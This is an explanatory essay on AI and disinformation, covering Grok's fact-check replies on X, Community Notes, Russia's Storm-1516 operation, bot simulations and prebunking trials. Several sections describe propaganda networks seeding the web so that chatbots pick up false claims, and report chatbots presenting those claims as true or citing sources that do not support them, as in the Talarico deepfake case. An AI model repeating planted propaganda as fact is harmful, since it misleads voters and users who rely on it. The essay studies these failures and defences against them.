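Users who doubt a post can also tag Grok in a reply and ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok's median delay was 59 seconds, and it had answered about 30 queries for every post that ever displayed a note.

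Grok's answers reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that the median reply got 44 views and no likes. Grok also replies only when someone asks. The median request to verify something came about six hours after the post, when much of its audience had already seen it. The median wait for a public note was longer, at 21 hours.

Grok can confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes can't. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in this sample, and X's rules kept all of them hidden. Of the questioned posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Confirmation matters because someone who wrongly rejects accurate news is also misinformed, and that would help a malicious campaign that aims to spread distrust.

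Grok's accuracy depends on the test. Renault and colleagues first compared its answers on 100 posts with human fact-checkers' verdicts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In a newer version of the study, described by Wack and Warren, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%. By that measure, Grok was about as reliable as another professional fact-checker. But the low agreement among the fact-checkers also shows that many of these posts are hard to classify.

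Breaking news is harder to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found serious problems in Grok's answers from the first days of that conflict. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models did poorly at assigning detailed accuracy ratings, even with web search, but improved when researchers gave them carefully chosen evidence. Newer models probably do better, but they still depend on the sources they find, which can include propaganda. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most readers had no easy way to check them.

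Grok may also weaken human participation in Community Notes. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch. Other changes at the time might explain this, but if people who ask Grok stop rating notes, Community Notes will have fewer ratings, which are already what it most lacks.

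### Corrections that do harm

Many of Grok's answers appear in public, under the post of the person whose claim is in doubt. An experiment that predates current chatbots gives some reason for caution. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. They then used bot accounts that looked like ordinary people to reply politely in public, with a link to a fact-check.

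Over the next 24 hours, the quality of the news sources that these users retweeted fell by about 1%. Their retweets also became slightly more partisan, and the language in them became about 3% more toxic. The replies had no significant effect on the tweets that the users wrote themselves. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that being corrected in public makes people think about their social standing instead of accuracy. Writing a tweet takes some thought anyway, whereas people often retweet without much.

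These effects are small, and the researchers measured them over a short time. They could still matter to anyone who plans to send millions of automated replies, especially since AI-written replies to hate speech did not clearly improve people's behaviour either. The experiment didn't measure how much the replies helped onlookers, so it can't show whether they did more harm than good.

Newer evidence is only indirect. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compared the replies to 50 corrections made through Grok with the replies to 50 that people wrote themselves. It concerns hostility towards the person making the correction, and doesn't show what the corrected person shares afterwards. Community Notes may cause less embarrassment, because a note reflects the judgment of a group of raters rather than one stranger. The rise in deletions suggests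 that some posters accept the correction, or at least prefer not to leave the post up. Chuai and colleagues did not report whether those posters shared better material afterwards.

Corrections can also mislead the people who read them. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them false. Participants were shown ChatGPT's fact-checks, given the choice to see them, shown human fact-checks, or shown none. Human fact-checks improved people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but ChatGPT's did not significantly improve it, even though ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines.

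ChatGPT had trouble mostly with the true headlines. It recognised only about 15% of them as true and was unsure about most of the others. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by roughly 13%. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by roughly 9%, perhaps because people took "unsure" to mean the story might well be true.

Later experiments had better results. Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, which improved the accuracy of their beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still helped when readers knew that AI had been involved. The harm that DeVerna and colleagues found therefore seems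 to have come from a weak fact-checker rather than from people's reaction to the use of AI.

Two of the risks remain even with better models. When Renault and colleagues told participants that a fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to it, which did not happen with Perplexity. A defender can therefore lose part of its audience through its choice of chatbot. Uncertain verdicts are also still common. Grok gave a mixed answer on 20% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and an honest fact-checker can't avoid such answers when the evidence is unclear.

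## Russian fake stories and the chatbots that repeat them

The value of a correction depends on how much harm the false story did. The harm from foreign propaganda is hard to measure, and researchers disagree about its size. A Russian operation in 2016 seems to have changed very few votes, but a newer one has changed what people talk about. One of the newer operation's stories has also appeared in answers from chatbots, which many people use to check claims.

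### Votes and opinions in 2016

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that impersonated Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) looked for effects of this campaign on 1,496 American Twitter users. The users answered surveys in April and just before the election, and later said how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts from every account each user followed, 1.2 billion in all, and used Twitter's own list to find the ones from Russian accounts.

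An estimated 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian operation, but most would have seen very few. In the study, 1% of participants accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the operation mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

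Eady and colleagues found no sign that people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views on eight election issues or came to see the candidates as further apart. They estimated that the posts lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The estimate was also close to zero on a broader measure that also counted people who switched to a third party or stayed at home. Trump won Michigan by only about 0.2 points, so the study isn't precise enough to rule out a decisive gain for him in the closest states, though its best estimate is a small loss.

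The study covered only Twitter and left out other parts of the Russian effort, such as the hacking of politicians' emails. The researchers could not randomly assign people to see the posts. The study could also have missed any effect on people who never received the posts themselves.

### Invented purchases by the Zelenskyys

Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) argue in *State-sponsored agenda setting* that this last gap could be large. Someone may never see a Russian post but still hear the story from a friend or read it in another user's words. If people in the comparison group have also heard the story, the two groups will look alike even when the story has influenced both.

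The three Clemson University researchers therefore measured how much false stories changed public conversation. They studied Storm-1516, a Russian operation active in the West since 2023. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, links it to Russian military intelligence and to former staff of the troll factory that ran the 2016 accounts. In December 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, called Storm-1516 one of the most prolific and fastest-growing Russian influence operations.

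Storm-1516 usually invents a story and publishes it on a website that looks like a Western news outlet. It then pays social media influencers to repeat the story, and ordinary users pass it on without knowing where it came from. Researchers call this *narrative laundering*, because each step makes the source harder to trace.

NewsGuard says that bots also spread the stories, but the French government agency Viginum examined 77 of the stories and found no widespread use of bot networks. Storm-1516 is therefore probably not an AI swarm (many AI-run accounts working together), though it does use AI to fabricate material. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* describes a study of nearly 23,000 articles on DCWeekly, a fake news site in a Russian-backed network. The study found that AI tools helped the site's operators double their output, and that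 the articles remained as persuasive as before.

Between July 2023 and December 2024, Storm-1516 released 11 stories claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought luxuries such as yachts, a French vineyard and Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had previously mentioned Cartier or Bugatti in connection with the couple, so Warren and colleagues could follow each story by counting the X posts and Google searches that contained both the couple's name and the brand's. They also used the language model GPT-4o mini to go through 40,000 randomly chosen posts about the couple and pick out those that accused them of corruption or expressed suspicion of it, leaving out fact-checks.

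| Share of all posts or searches about the Zelenskyys | Average before the story | Change in the week of release (points) | Change one week later (points) | Change two weeks later (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X with the story's keywords | under 0.1% | +7.6 | +0.9 | +1.6, not significant |
| Posts on X suggesting corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 | −0.6, not significant | −0.6, not significant |
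| Google searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

X users wrote around 75,000 posts a day about the couple, so 7.6% is roughly 40,000 posts in a week. Posts suggesting corruption rose by nearly as much as posts with the keywords, so the stories added new accusations and didn't just replace old ones.

The method attributes anything unusual in the week of a story's release to that story. That is reasonable for the keywords, since few people would have linked Zelenskyy to Bugatti by coincidence, but less safe for corruption in general. If Storm-1516 released its stories when Ukrainian corruption was already about to make news, the 6.8-point figure is too high. Undetected bots could have inflated the number of posts, but the results were similar when the researchers removed the accounts with the fewest followers. The rise in Google searches also suggests that real people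 were interested.

Each effect was brief. Averaged over the 18 months, the 11 stories added about one accusation of corruption to every hundred posts about the couple. But they were only 17% of Storm-1516's known output in that period. Warren and colleagues estimate that if the other stories worked as well, which nobody has tested, the operation accounted for 7% to 10% of the conversation on its chosen subjects throughout.

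### What a rebuttal does to the conversation

In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, a podcast hosted by Jackson and Hendrix (2026), Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, said the Russians are "trying to change the conversation" and not necessarily anyone's beliefs. A politician who sees many posts about Ukrainian corruption may conclude that voters care about it, even if the posts haven't changed anyone's mind.

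Some politicians have helped spread the stories. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the one about yachts while arguing against money for Ukraine, and Meduza reports that Vice President JD Vance repeated another. Support for Ukraine has since fallen among Republican-leaning Americans but not among Democrats. Warren and colleagues mention this decline but don't claim that Storm-1516 caused it, and Republican leaders' opposition to aid is a simpler explanation.

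If a false story is meant to draw attention to a subject, rebutting it publicly may help it succeed. Fact-checkers examined nearly all of the 11 stories, often quickly, but posts suggesting corruption outnumbered fact-checks by more than 27 to 1. A benevolent agent could easily write enough rebuttals to close that gap. Suppose that 17 of every 100 posts about Zelenskyy suggest that he is corrupt, and an AI adds 17 that deny it. Readers would see a fairer discussion, with accusations falling from 17% to 14.5% of all posts, but the share of posts about whether he is corrupt, the subject Russia chose, would rise from 17% to 29%.

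Other kinds of correction avoid this. Community Notes appear under the false post and cut its later reposts by nearly half, which reduces the attention it receives. Private conversations with a debunking AI add nothing to the public discussion, and they made people much less willing to say they would publish a post in favour of a conspiracy theory.

The Google results show that many people looked up a story in the week it appeared, which is when a private answer could be most useful. Some of them presumably wanted to know whether the story was true. Unlike most people fact-checkers try to reach, they had already heard it and were asking about it. A chatbot that answers them correctly can correct the story without the delay and narrow reach that limit public corrections.

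### How a false story gets into a chatbot's answer

A chatbot can pick up a false story from its training data or from a web search. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, and a claim that appears on many pages can influence what a model later writes. Training is slow, so a new story takes months to enter a model this way, but it may then stay until the company trains another one. Many chatbots also search the web when someone asks a question and base their answers on the pages they find, which can be only an hour old.

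Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that publishes large numbers of false claims. NewsGuard, which did the study, believes the network aims to influence chatbots more than human readers. NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of the answers it tested.

Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a *data void*. On such a subject, even a few fake stories can outnumber the accurate ones. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia falsely claimed to have captured. Mainstream news outlets had no reason to report that nothing had happened there, so a search for the capture returned mostly Russian state media and sites that agreed with them.

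GDI put questions about such subjects to Claude Sonnet 5, from the American company Anthropic, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. For each model, it examined 128 answers on false or contested claims. The table gives the results as shares of all these answers.

| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it and flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
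| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

Claude and Mistral repeated the claims about equally often, but Claude was three times as likely to warn the reader. When asked about the village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral was asked the same question eight times and changed its answer each time. Once it found no evidence that Russia had taken the village, and other times it stated the capture as fact. Two people who check the same story can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

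GDI also tested whether it helps to stop the chatbot from reading known propaganda sites. It compared 34 of Claude's answers with and without a list of 191 excluded sites. The list cut the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 to one. But Claude agreed with the false claim about as often as before, in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other. The test was too small to settle whether such a list helps. Still, a list can't remove a claim that other sites have already copied, and it doesn't supply the accurate reporting that is missing.

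### How often chatbots get it wrong

GDI chose its questions to find weaknesses, so its figures don't describe chatbots' answers in general. Other tests have produced much better results. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, all less than a year old. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to the full title of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv, but it was Russia that had shelled it. Every chatbot caught the mistake, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026). Across all the questions, chatbots were more likely than search engines to challenge the false stories.

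Many people who now ask a chatbot would otherwise have used a search engine, so the comparison between the two is important. A chatbot that makes mistakes can still leave the public better informed than a search engine would.

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an audit that falls between these two tests. It used 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an outlet under EU sanctions. One claim was that Ukraine used the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). Of about 3,000 answers from five models, roughly one in six reportedly supported or amplified the claims and about half rebutted them.

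So the chatbots argued against the claims about three times as often as they spread them. If a supportive answer does as much harm as a rebuttal does good, the chatbots did more good than harm on these subjects. On the same assumption, Claude did more good than harm in GDI's test, and Mistral did more harm than good. But nobody has measured whether these effects are equal. A person who already doubts a story may learn little from a rebuttal, while a chatbot's support might convince them it is true.

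*Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, points out that Demos asked leading questions about fake stories. Someone who had never seen the stories would not ask such questions, so the audit is weak evidence of how often ordinary users receive propaganda. It is more relevant to people who have just seen one of the stories and want to check it.

The blog accepts the one-in-six figure but disputes Demos's claim that Russia designed websites to influence AI. Russia put many fake sites on the web long before chatbots existed, and chatbots may simply be drawing on them. In 2025, ISD tested four chatbots on the war in Ukraine and also pointed to data voids. It found that almost a fifth of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, though an answer can cite a source to contradict it.

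The propagandists' motive affects which remedy will last. If chatbots pick up propaganda by accident, more reliable reporting on neglected subjects should solve much of the problem. But propagandists who target chatbots can invent a new subject as soon as reporters have covered the old one.

### The Talarico video

A Storm-1516 story tested these systems during the 2026 midterm elections. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an online video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexually assaulting a former student. The video was probably AI-generated. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reported that the real former student denied the accusation and said the video was fake. Graphika and other researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, which had spread a similar false accusation about Tim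 Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

The video had more than 850,000 viewers in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. By then, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to NewsGuard tests described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview, which writes the summary above Google's search results, cited sources that did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September.

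The story was less than a day old, so the chatbots almost certainly found it by searching the web, not from their training. At that point there was no authoritative rebuttal to find. The same delay limits Community Notes, and a chatbot that answers within seconds can't avoid it when the reporting it depends on doesn't exist yet.

The case counts against Yann LeCun's prediction that a voter's AI assistant would discard propaganda as a spam filter discards junk mail. A spam filter can judge a message by its resemblance to earlier junk, but an assistant has to determine whether a new accusation against a politician is true, and some accusations that first appear on obscure accounts are true. An assistant could have detected that this story had only one source and closely resembled an earlier Storm-1516 fake, but it would still have had to tell the user that its conclusion was uncertain.

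Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article and used to direct the US government's centre on foreign influence, recommends that chatbots warn people when information is scarce or poorly sourced, as many search engines do. Such a warning would have been much better than repeating the accusation. It might not protect everyone, since people in one experiment believed false headlines slightly more when ChatGPT said it was unsure about them.

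Brandt also argues that a chatbot gives a false claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". That is plausible, but NewsGuard's tests show only that the tools could give the wrong answer. Nobody knows how many voters asked a chatbot about Talarico or believed what it said. The video had 850,000 viewers, who may have greatly outnumbered the people who got the wrong answer from a chatbot. Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence chatbots.

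### Whether the danger is exaggerated

AI has made propaganda cheap to produce, but that doesn't mean people notice it. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign and an Iranian one that had used ChatGPT. The Record reported that the Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to draw little attention. The Iranian operators had more success with seven fake journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those journalists' names. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

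Of these efforts, the comments most resemble what an AI swarm would do, and they failed. The articles appeared in outlets that already had readers, and a benevolent agent's comments would need readers too.

OpenAI's evidence is limited because the company can describe only the campaigns it caught, and the ones it missed may have been more skilful. It also has a commercial interest in reporting that criminals and governments gain little from its product. But its finding is consistent with the 2016 study and with Graphika and Stanford's examination of fake American accounts, most of whose posts received hardly any response.

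Some researchers think that fear of propaganda can do more damage than the propaganda itself. Warren and colleagues quote a warning by Olga Belogolova and others that fixating on foreign disinformation may encourage a "conspiratorial outlook", in which people dismiss those who disagree with them as mouthpieces of foreign spies. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign of 2016 may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Doubts about whether Trump had won fairly may then have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020.

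Exaggerated ideas about Russian bots are still common. In October 2026, people claimed that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced the bots. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, found no good evidence for this and added that researchers now have less access to the data needed to check the claim.

In 2016, a benevolent agent that replied to every Russian post would have had little to correct, because the posts had no measurable effect on opinions. It might also have persuaded more people that foreign agents were everywhere. The case for responding to the Talarico video is stronger because it reached hundreds of thousands of people while they were voting. But most of them saw it on the first day, when the defenders' chatbots could not give reliable information about it.

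## Warning people in advance, in simulation and in practice

The false story about James Talarico spread before anyone had published a rebuttal. A defender who reached people before the story did would avoid this delay. In *BotSim*, Ng and Carley (2026) tried to work out how many benevolent agents this would take by simulating a society in which bots that spread conspiracy theories compete with useful bots. They concluded that putting out good information works better than correcting bad information.

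### A simulated society of 1,000 people

The simulated people live in a network of close-knit groups with a few links between them. None of them believes the conspiracy theory at the start. In the main tests, 200 bad bots join them, along with a varying number of useful bots. Some useful bots correct bad messages, and others only spread good ones. Each time step has four stages:

1. **Generating.** Each person has a 40% chance of writing one message, which is good or bad depending on what they believe. Bad bots and good-message bots have the same chance of writing two. Correcting bots write nothing of their own.
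2. **Consuming.** People read each message they received in the previous step with a probability of 80%. Messages never change a bot.
3. **Passing on.** People and bots send messages on to their neighbours, again with a probability of 80%. Unconverted people pass on both kinds, while converted people pass on only bad ones. Bad bots turn good messages into bad ones, and correcting bots do the reverse.
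4. **Changing state.** People change their belief once the messages they have consumed reach a threshold of 72. This number is the middle of a range from a survey study, in which people needed between about 5 and 139 exposures to form a stable opinion.

A run ends when everyone believes the theory, or after 100 steps. Ng and Carley ran each combination of settings 15 times.

| Useful bots | Steps until believers are a majority | Steps until everyone believes |
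|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| Correcting bots | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| Good-message bots | 18.5 | 27.1 |

Without useful bots, believers became the majority whether there were 100 bad bots or 1,000. Either kind of useful bot delayed this by four or five steps on average. Only good-message bots prevented it, and only when there were at least 1.6 of them for every bad bot, or 320 in this society.

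The comparison is not quite fair, because Ng and Carley never tried more than 1.5 correcting bots per bad bot. Correcting bots might also have succeeded at 1.6. At lower ratios, the two kinds of bot differed by less than one step, which is well within the spread of the results.

The results also conflict. In the tests with 200 bad bots, everyone always ended up believing the theory if the only useful bots were correcting ones. Ng and Carley report that this never happened in a larger set of tests, which included many of the same settings. Their conclusion that useful bots prevent a completely conspiratorial society is based on the larger set.

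### Why the bad bots win so easily

In the first step, 1,000 people write about 400 good messages. Bad bots write about 160 bad messages if there are 200 of them, or 80 if there are 100. The bad side still wins every time, so the cause must be the rules for what happens to messages afterwards. Unconverted people spread bad messages as well as good ones, and bad bots turn good messages into bad ones. People who come to believe the bad messages also stop writing and passing on good ones.

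Ng and Carley base the rule about believers on research which found that people with stronger conspiracy beliefs share less varied material. The simulation turns this tendency into an absolute rule. Once believers are a majority, they never become a minority again. Ng and Carley count this as a sign that the simulation is realistic, since real believers are hard to win back, but it follows largely from the rule they chose.

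The simulation also treats all messages as equally persuasive, whereas debunking chatbots changed people's beliefs far more than a list of facts did.

Other assumptions favour the defenders. The useful bots never make mistakes, whereas Podolak's system needed people to catch its false accusations. People read four out of five messages that reach them and treat a bot's message like a friend's. The useful bots also start with neighbours in the network. *Carthago Delenda Est* (2024), a simulation based on the online argument about wearing masks, includes runs in which bots start at the edge of the network, more like a new account with no followers.

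The figure of 1.6 therefore can't be used to estimate how many bots a real defender would need. The true figure could be much higher if most people ignored the bots, or much lower if believers still passed on some accurate information.

The simulation also doesn't show that acting *first* helps. The good-message bots start at the same time as the bad ones, and reading a good message doesn't make anyone more resistant to the next bad one. The good-message bots have an advantage because they add messages of their own, while a correcting bot must wait for something to correct. Ng and Carley leave the effect of timing to future research.

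### Early and late correction in another simulation

*Dynamic Simulation Framework for Disinformation Dissemination and Correction With Social Bots* (Qiao, Li et al., 2025) did vary the timing. It simulated six communities on X, including politics, sport and entertainment, each based on about 100 real users. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, estimated how well each user could resist false stories and interpreted what users wrote when they quoted a post. Malicious bots made up 15% of each community and correcting bots 5%.

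Early correction reduced the share of people spreading a false story in five of the six communities. Factual corrections worked better than personal stories in business, politics and technology, and neither made much difference in entertainment. Corrections that started later had little effect in most communities, and in politics they sometimes made matters worse.

Qiao and colleagues suggest that people who had already seen a lot of the false story came to distrust the corrections. But in their formula, a correction can only increase a person's resistance, so the harm must have arisen indirectly, for example through the way the language model portrayed users, or by chance.

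Correcting bots could thus help when malicious bots outnumbered them three to one, whereas in BotSim even good-message bots had to outnumber the bad ones. The simulations measure different outcomes, and Qiao and colleagues tried only one ratio, so these ratios aren't estimates of the same number.

The more important difference is how ordinary people behave. In the simulation by Qiao and colleagues, people became more resistant over time even without bots to correct the story, because those who rejected it corrected it for others. In BotSim, people left to themselves all end up believing the theory. The simulations therefore lead to different conclusions about whether society needs benevolent bots at all, because the teams made different assumptions about people.

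### How prebunking works

Experiments on real people give better evidence than simulations about warning people in advance. Most research on prebunking draws on *inoculation theory*, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. An inoculation message warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weak example of such an attempt and explains what is wrong with it.

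Early studies warned people about particular arguments. Many newer ones teach people to recognise techniques used in many kinds of false stories, such as frightening language or a false choice between two options. Defenders don't need to predict the next story or check whether it is true, so they avoid the delay that makes Community Notes arrive too late for many viewers.

The disadvantage is that recognizing a technique gives only a clue about whether a claim is true. An accusation of sexual assault is upsetting whether or not it is true, so someone who had learned to notice emotional language still would not have known whether to believe the video about Talarico.

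In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique. The researchers made the videos with Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats. In six experiments with 6,464 Americans, participants watched one of the videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts, some using the technique and others neutral.

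In the first five experiments, the videos improved people's ability to tell which posts used the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The videos had a much smaller effect on which posts people said they would share, at 0.10 to 0.22 standard deviations, and for two of the videos this effect was not statistically significant.

### Trials on YouTube and Instagram

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as adverts on YouTube. Over 15 days, YouTube showed them to about 5.4 million Americans who had recently watched political or news videos, and 967,347 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube asked some of these viewers to name the technique in a single headline. One headline claimed that caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or does nothing. Similar users who had not seen the videos answered the same questions.

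Across 22,632 answers, the videos improved recognition by about 5%, slightly less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be worthwhile. The median answer came 18.4 hours after the video, so the trial can't show whether the effect lasted longer.

Each view cost only about five cents, but most people didn't watch. If the videos produced roughly five extra correct answers for every 100 viewers, they helped about 48,000 of the 5.4 million people offered them, or 9 in every 1,000. Those people could recognise a technique a day later, but they wouldn't necessarily reject a false story.

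Google has since shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people, according to *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026). One campaign reached 21 million Germans, and *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) mentions another before European Union elections. No chatbot in the persuasion experiments reached nearly as many people. But the German campaign, like the YouTube trial, measured success by asking people directly about manipulation techniques.

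Van der Linden and colleagues ran a newer trial on Instagram, and their results look far better. They aimed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation at 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The video used the example of an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, they polled people on whether another invented headline was manipulative. Of those who had watched at least half the video, 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of a control group. Five months later, the gap was still 22 percentage points.

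The size of this effect is doubtful. Instagram did not let the researchers assign people fully at random. They got 403 answers from each group, but had to approach 188,137 people in the control group and only 45,285 who had watched the video. The viewers were therefore about four times as likely to respond, which suggests that they were already more attentive or more interested in the subject. The control group also did worse than chance on the single two-answer question, so the question may have been confusing.

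A difference between the kinds of people who answered would also explain why the gap hadn't shrunk after five months. The researchers could not tell whether the same people answered both polls. They point out that a short message about one technique may be easier to remember than a longer lesson, which is plausible. But *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect of the earlier video on emotional language faded within 48 hours.

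### Whether people use what they learn

In that 2025 paper, the researchers tested whether a prebunking video changes what people post. They listed 967,640 Twitter/X users who followed accounts that had posted misinformation, and assigned half to see an advert about emotional manipulation and half to see one about children's learning. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in what they later posted or shared. In the first of the two studies, about 0.47% of the links each group posted led to unreliable sites.

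However, the trial couldn't have detected a realistic effect, because Twitter/X showed the adverts to only about 7.5% of the people on the list and didn't tell the researchers which people saw them. Even if the video had cut links to unreliable sites by 10% among those who saw it, the drop across the whole group would have been less than 1%.

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), including BotSim co-creator Carley, avoided this problem by building an imitation social media feed for *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through part of the feed, watched either the video about emotional language or an unrelated one, then kept scrolling. They could not skip the video.

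| Posts in the feed | Effect of the video on sharing emotional posts |
|---|---|
| Real tweets (two experiments) | None detected |
| Invented posts using five manipulation techniques | None detected |
| Invented posts testing emotional manipulation only | Less sharing (0.16 standard deviations) |

The results for real tweets are not strong evidence against prebunking. A tweet can be emotional without being manipulative, so a person who understood the video might properly share an upsetting but accurate story. This doesn't explain the results for the invented posts, which researchers wrote to be manipulative. Adding posts that used other techniques was enough to make the effect undetectable. A real feed is even more varied, and people watching an advert on their phones are likely to be less attentive than paid participants.

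None of these trials compared a warning with a later correction of the same false story, so they don't show whether warning first is better. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that warning people beforehand reduces their reliance on false information but doesn't eliminate it, and that specific warnings work better than general ones. But a specific warning requires the defender to know what is coming, which removes much of the advantage of teaching people the techniques used to mislead them.

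### Warnings that AI helps to prepare

AI could make specific warnings quicker to produce, but there is little evidence yet on how people respond to them. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested AI-written inoculation messages on language models rather than people.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on people, reported in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They used GPT-4o to identify the persuasion tactics in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, in 51 languages, and sorted the tactics into 13 groups, including conspiracy theories, appeals to authority and appeals to fear. They then prepared a briefing on how common each group was and which groups tended to appear together. The briefing ended with a reminder that a claim can use persuasion and still be true.

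In an experiment with 749 American adults, some participants read the full briefing and practised on three claims. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how believable they found 20 claims about recent events. GPT-4o had written the 13 false ones. The researchers measured how much higher people rated true claims than false ones.

The briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which could easily be due to chance. It widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims on subjects participants said were unfamiliar, and by almost nothing for familiar ones. This is encouraging because people most need help with stories they know nothing about. But the estimate for unfamiliar claims is imprecise, and the true gain could be close to zero.

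People seldom applied what the briefing taught them. Only 4.1% of their explanations for their ratings of false claims mentioned one of the strategies it covered, compared with 1.3% among people who had no briefing.

The same briefing had a much larger effect on a language model. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to answer as various American adults and rate claims about events after its training data ended. Without a briefing, it rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones. With the full briefing, the gap was 2.06 points. A model can check every claim against the whole briefing, whereas people soon forget it or don't bother to check it.

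This suggests that a list of manipulation techniques may be more useful to the AI assistant people consult than to the people themselves. It might have helped the chatbots that repeated the accusation against Talarico. However, GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a newer one may gain less. GPT-4o-mini might also have recognised the style of the false claims, since another OpenAI model wrote them all.

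### Whether warnings make people doubt the truth

Someone who learns to call everything false will catch every lie without getting better at judging what is true. Psychologists therefore measure *discrimination* (how well a person tells true from false) separately from *response bias* (how inclined they are to answer "false" whatever they see). The YouTube and Instagram trials used only manipulative headlines, so their results can't be used to distinguish the two.

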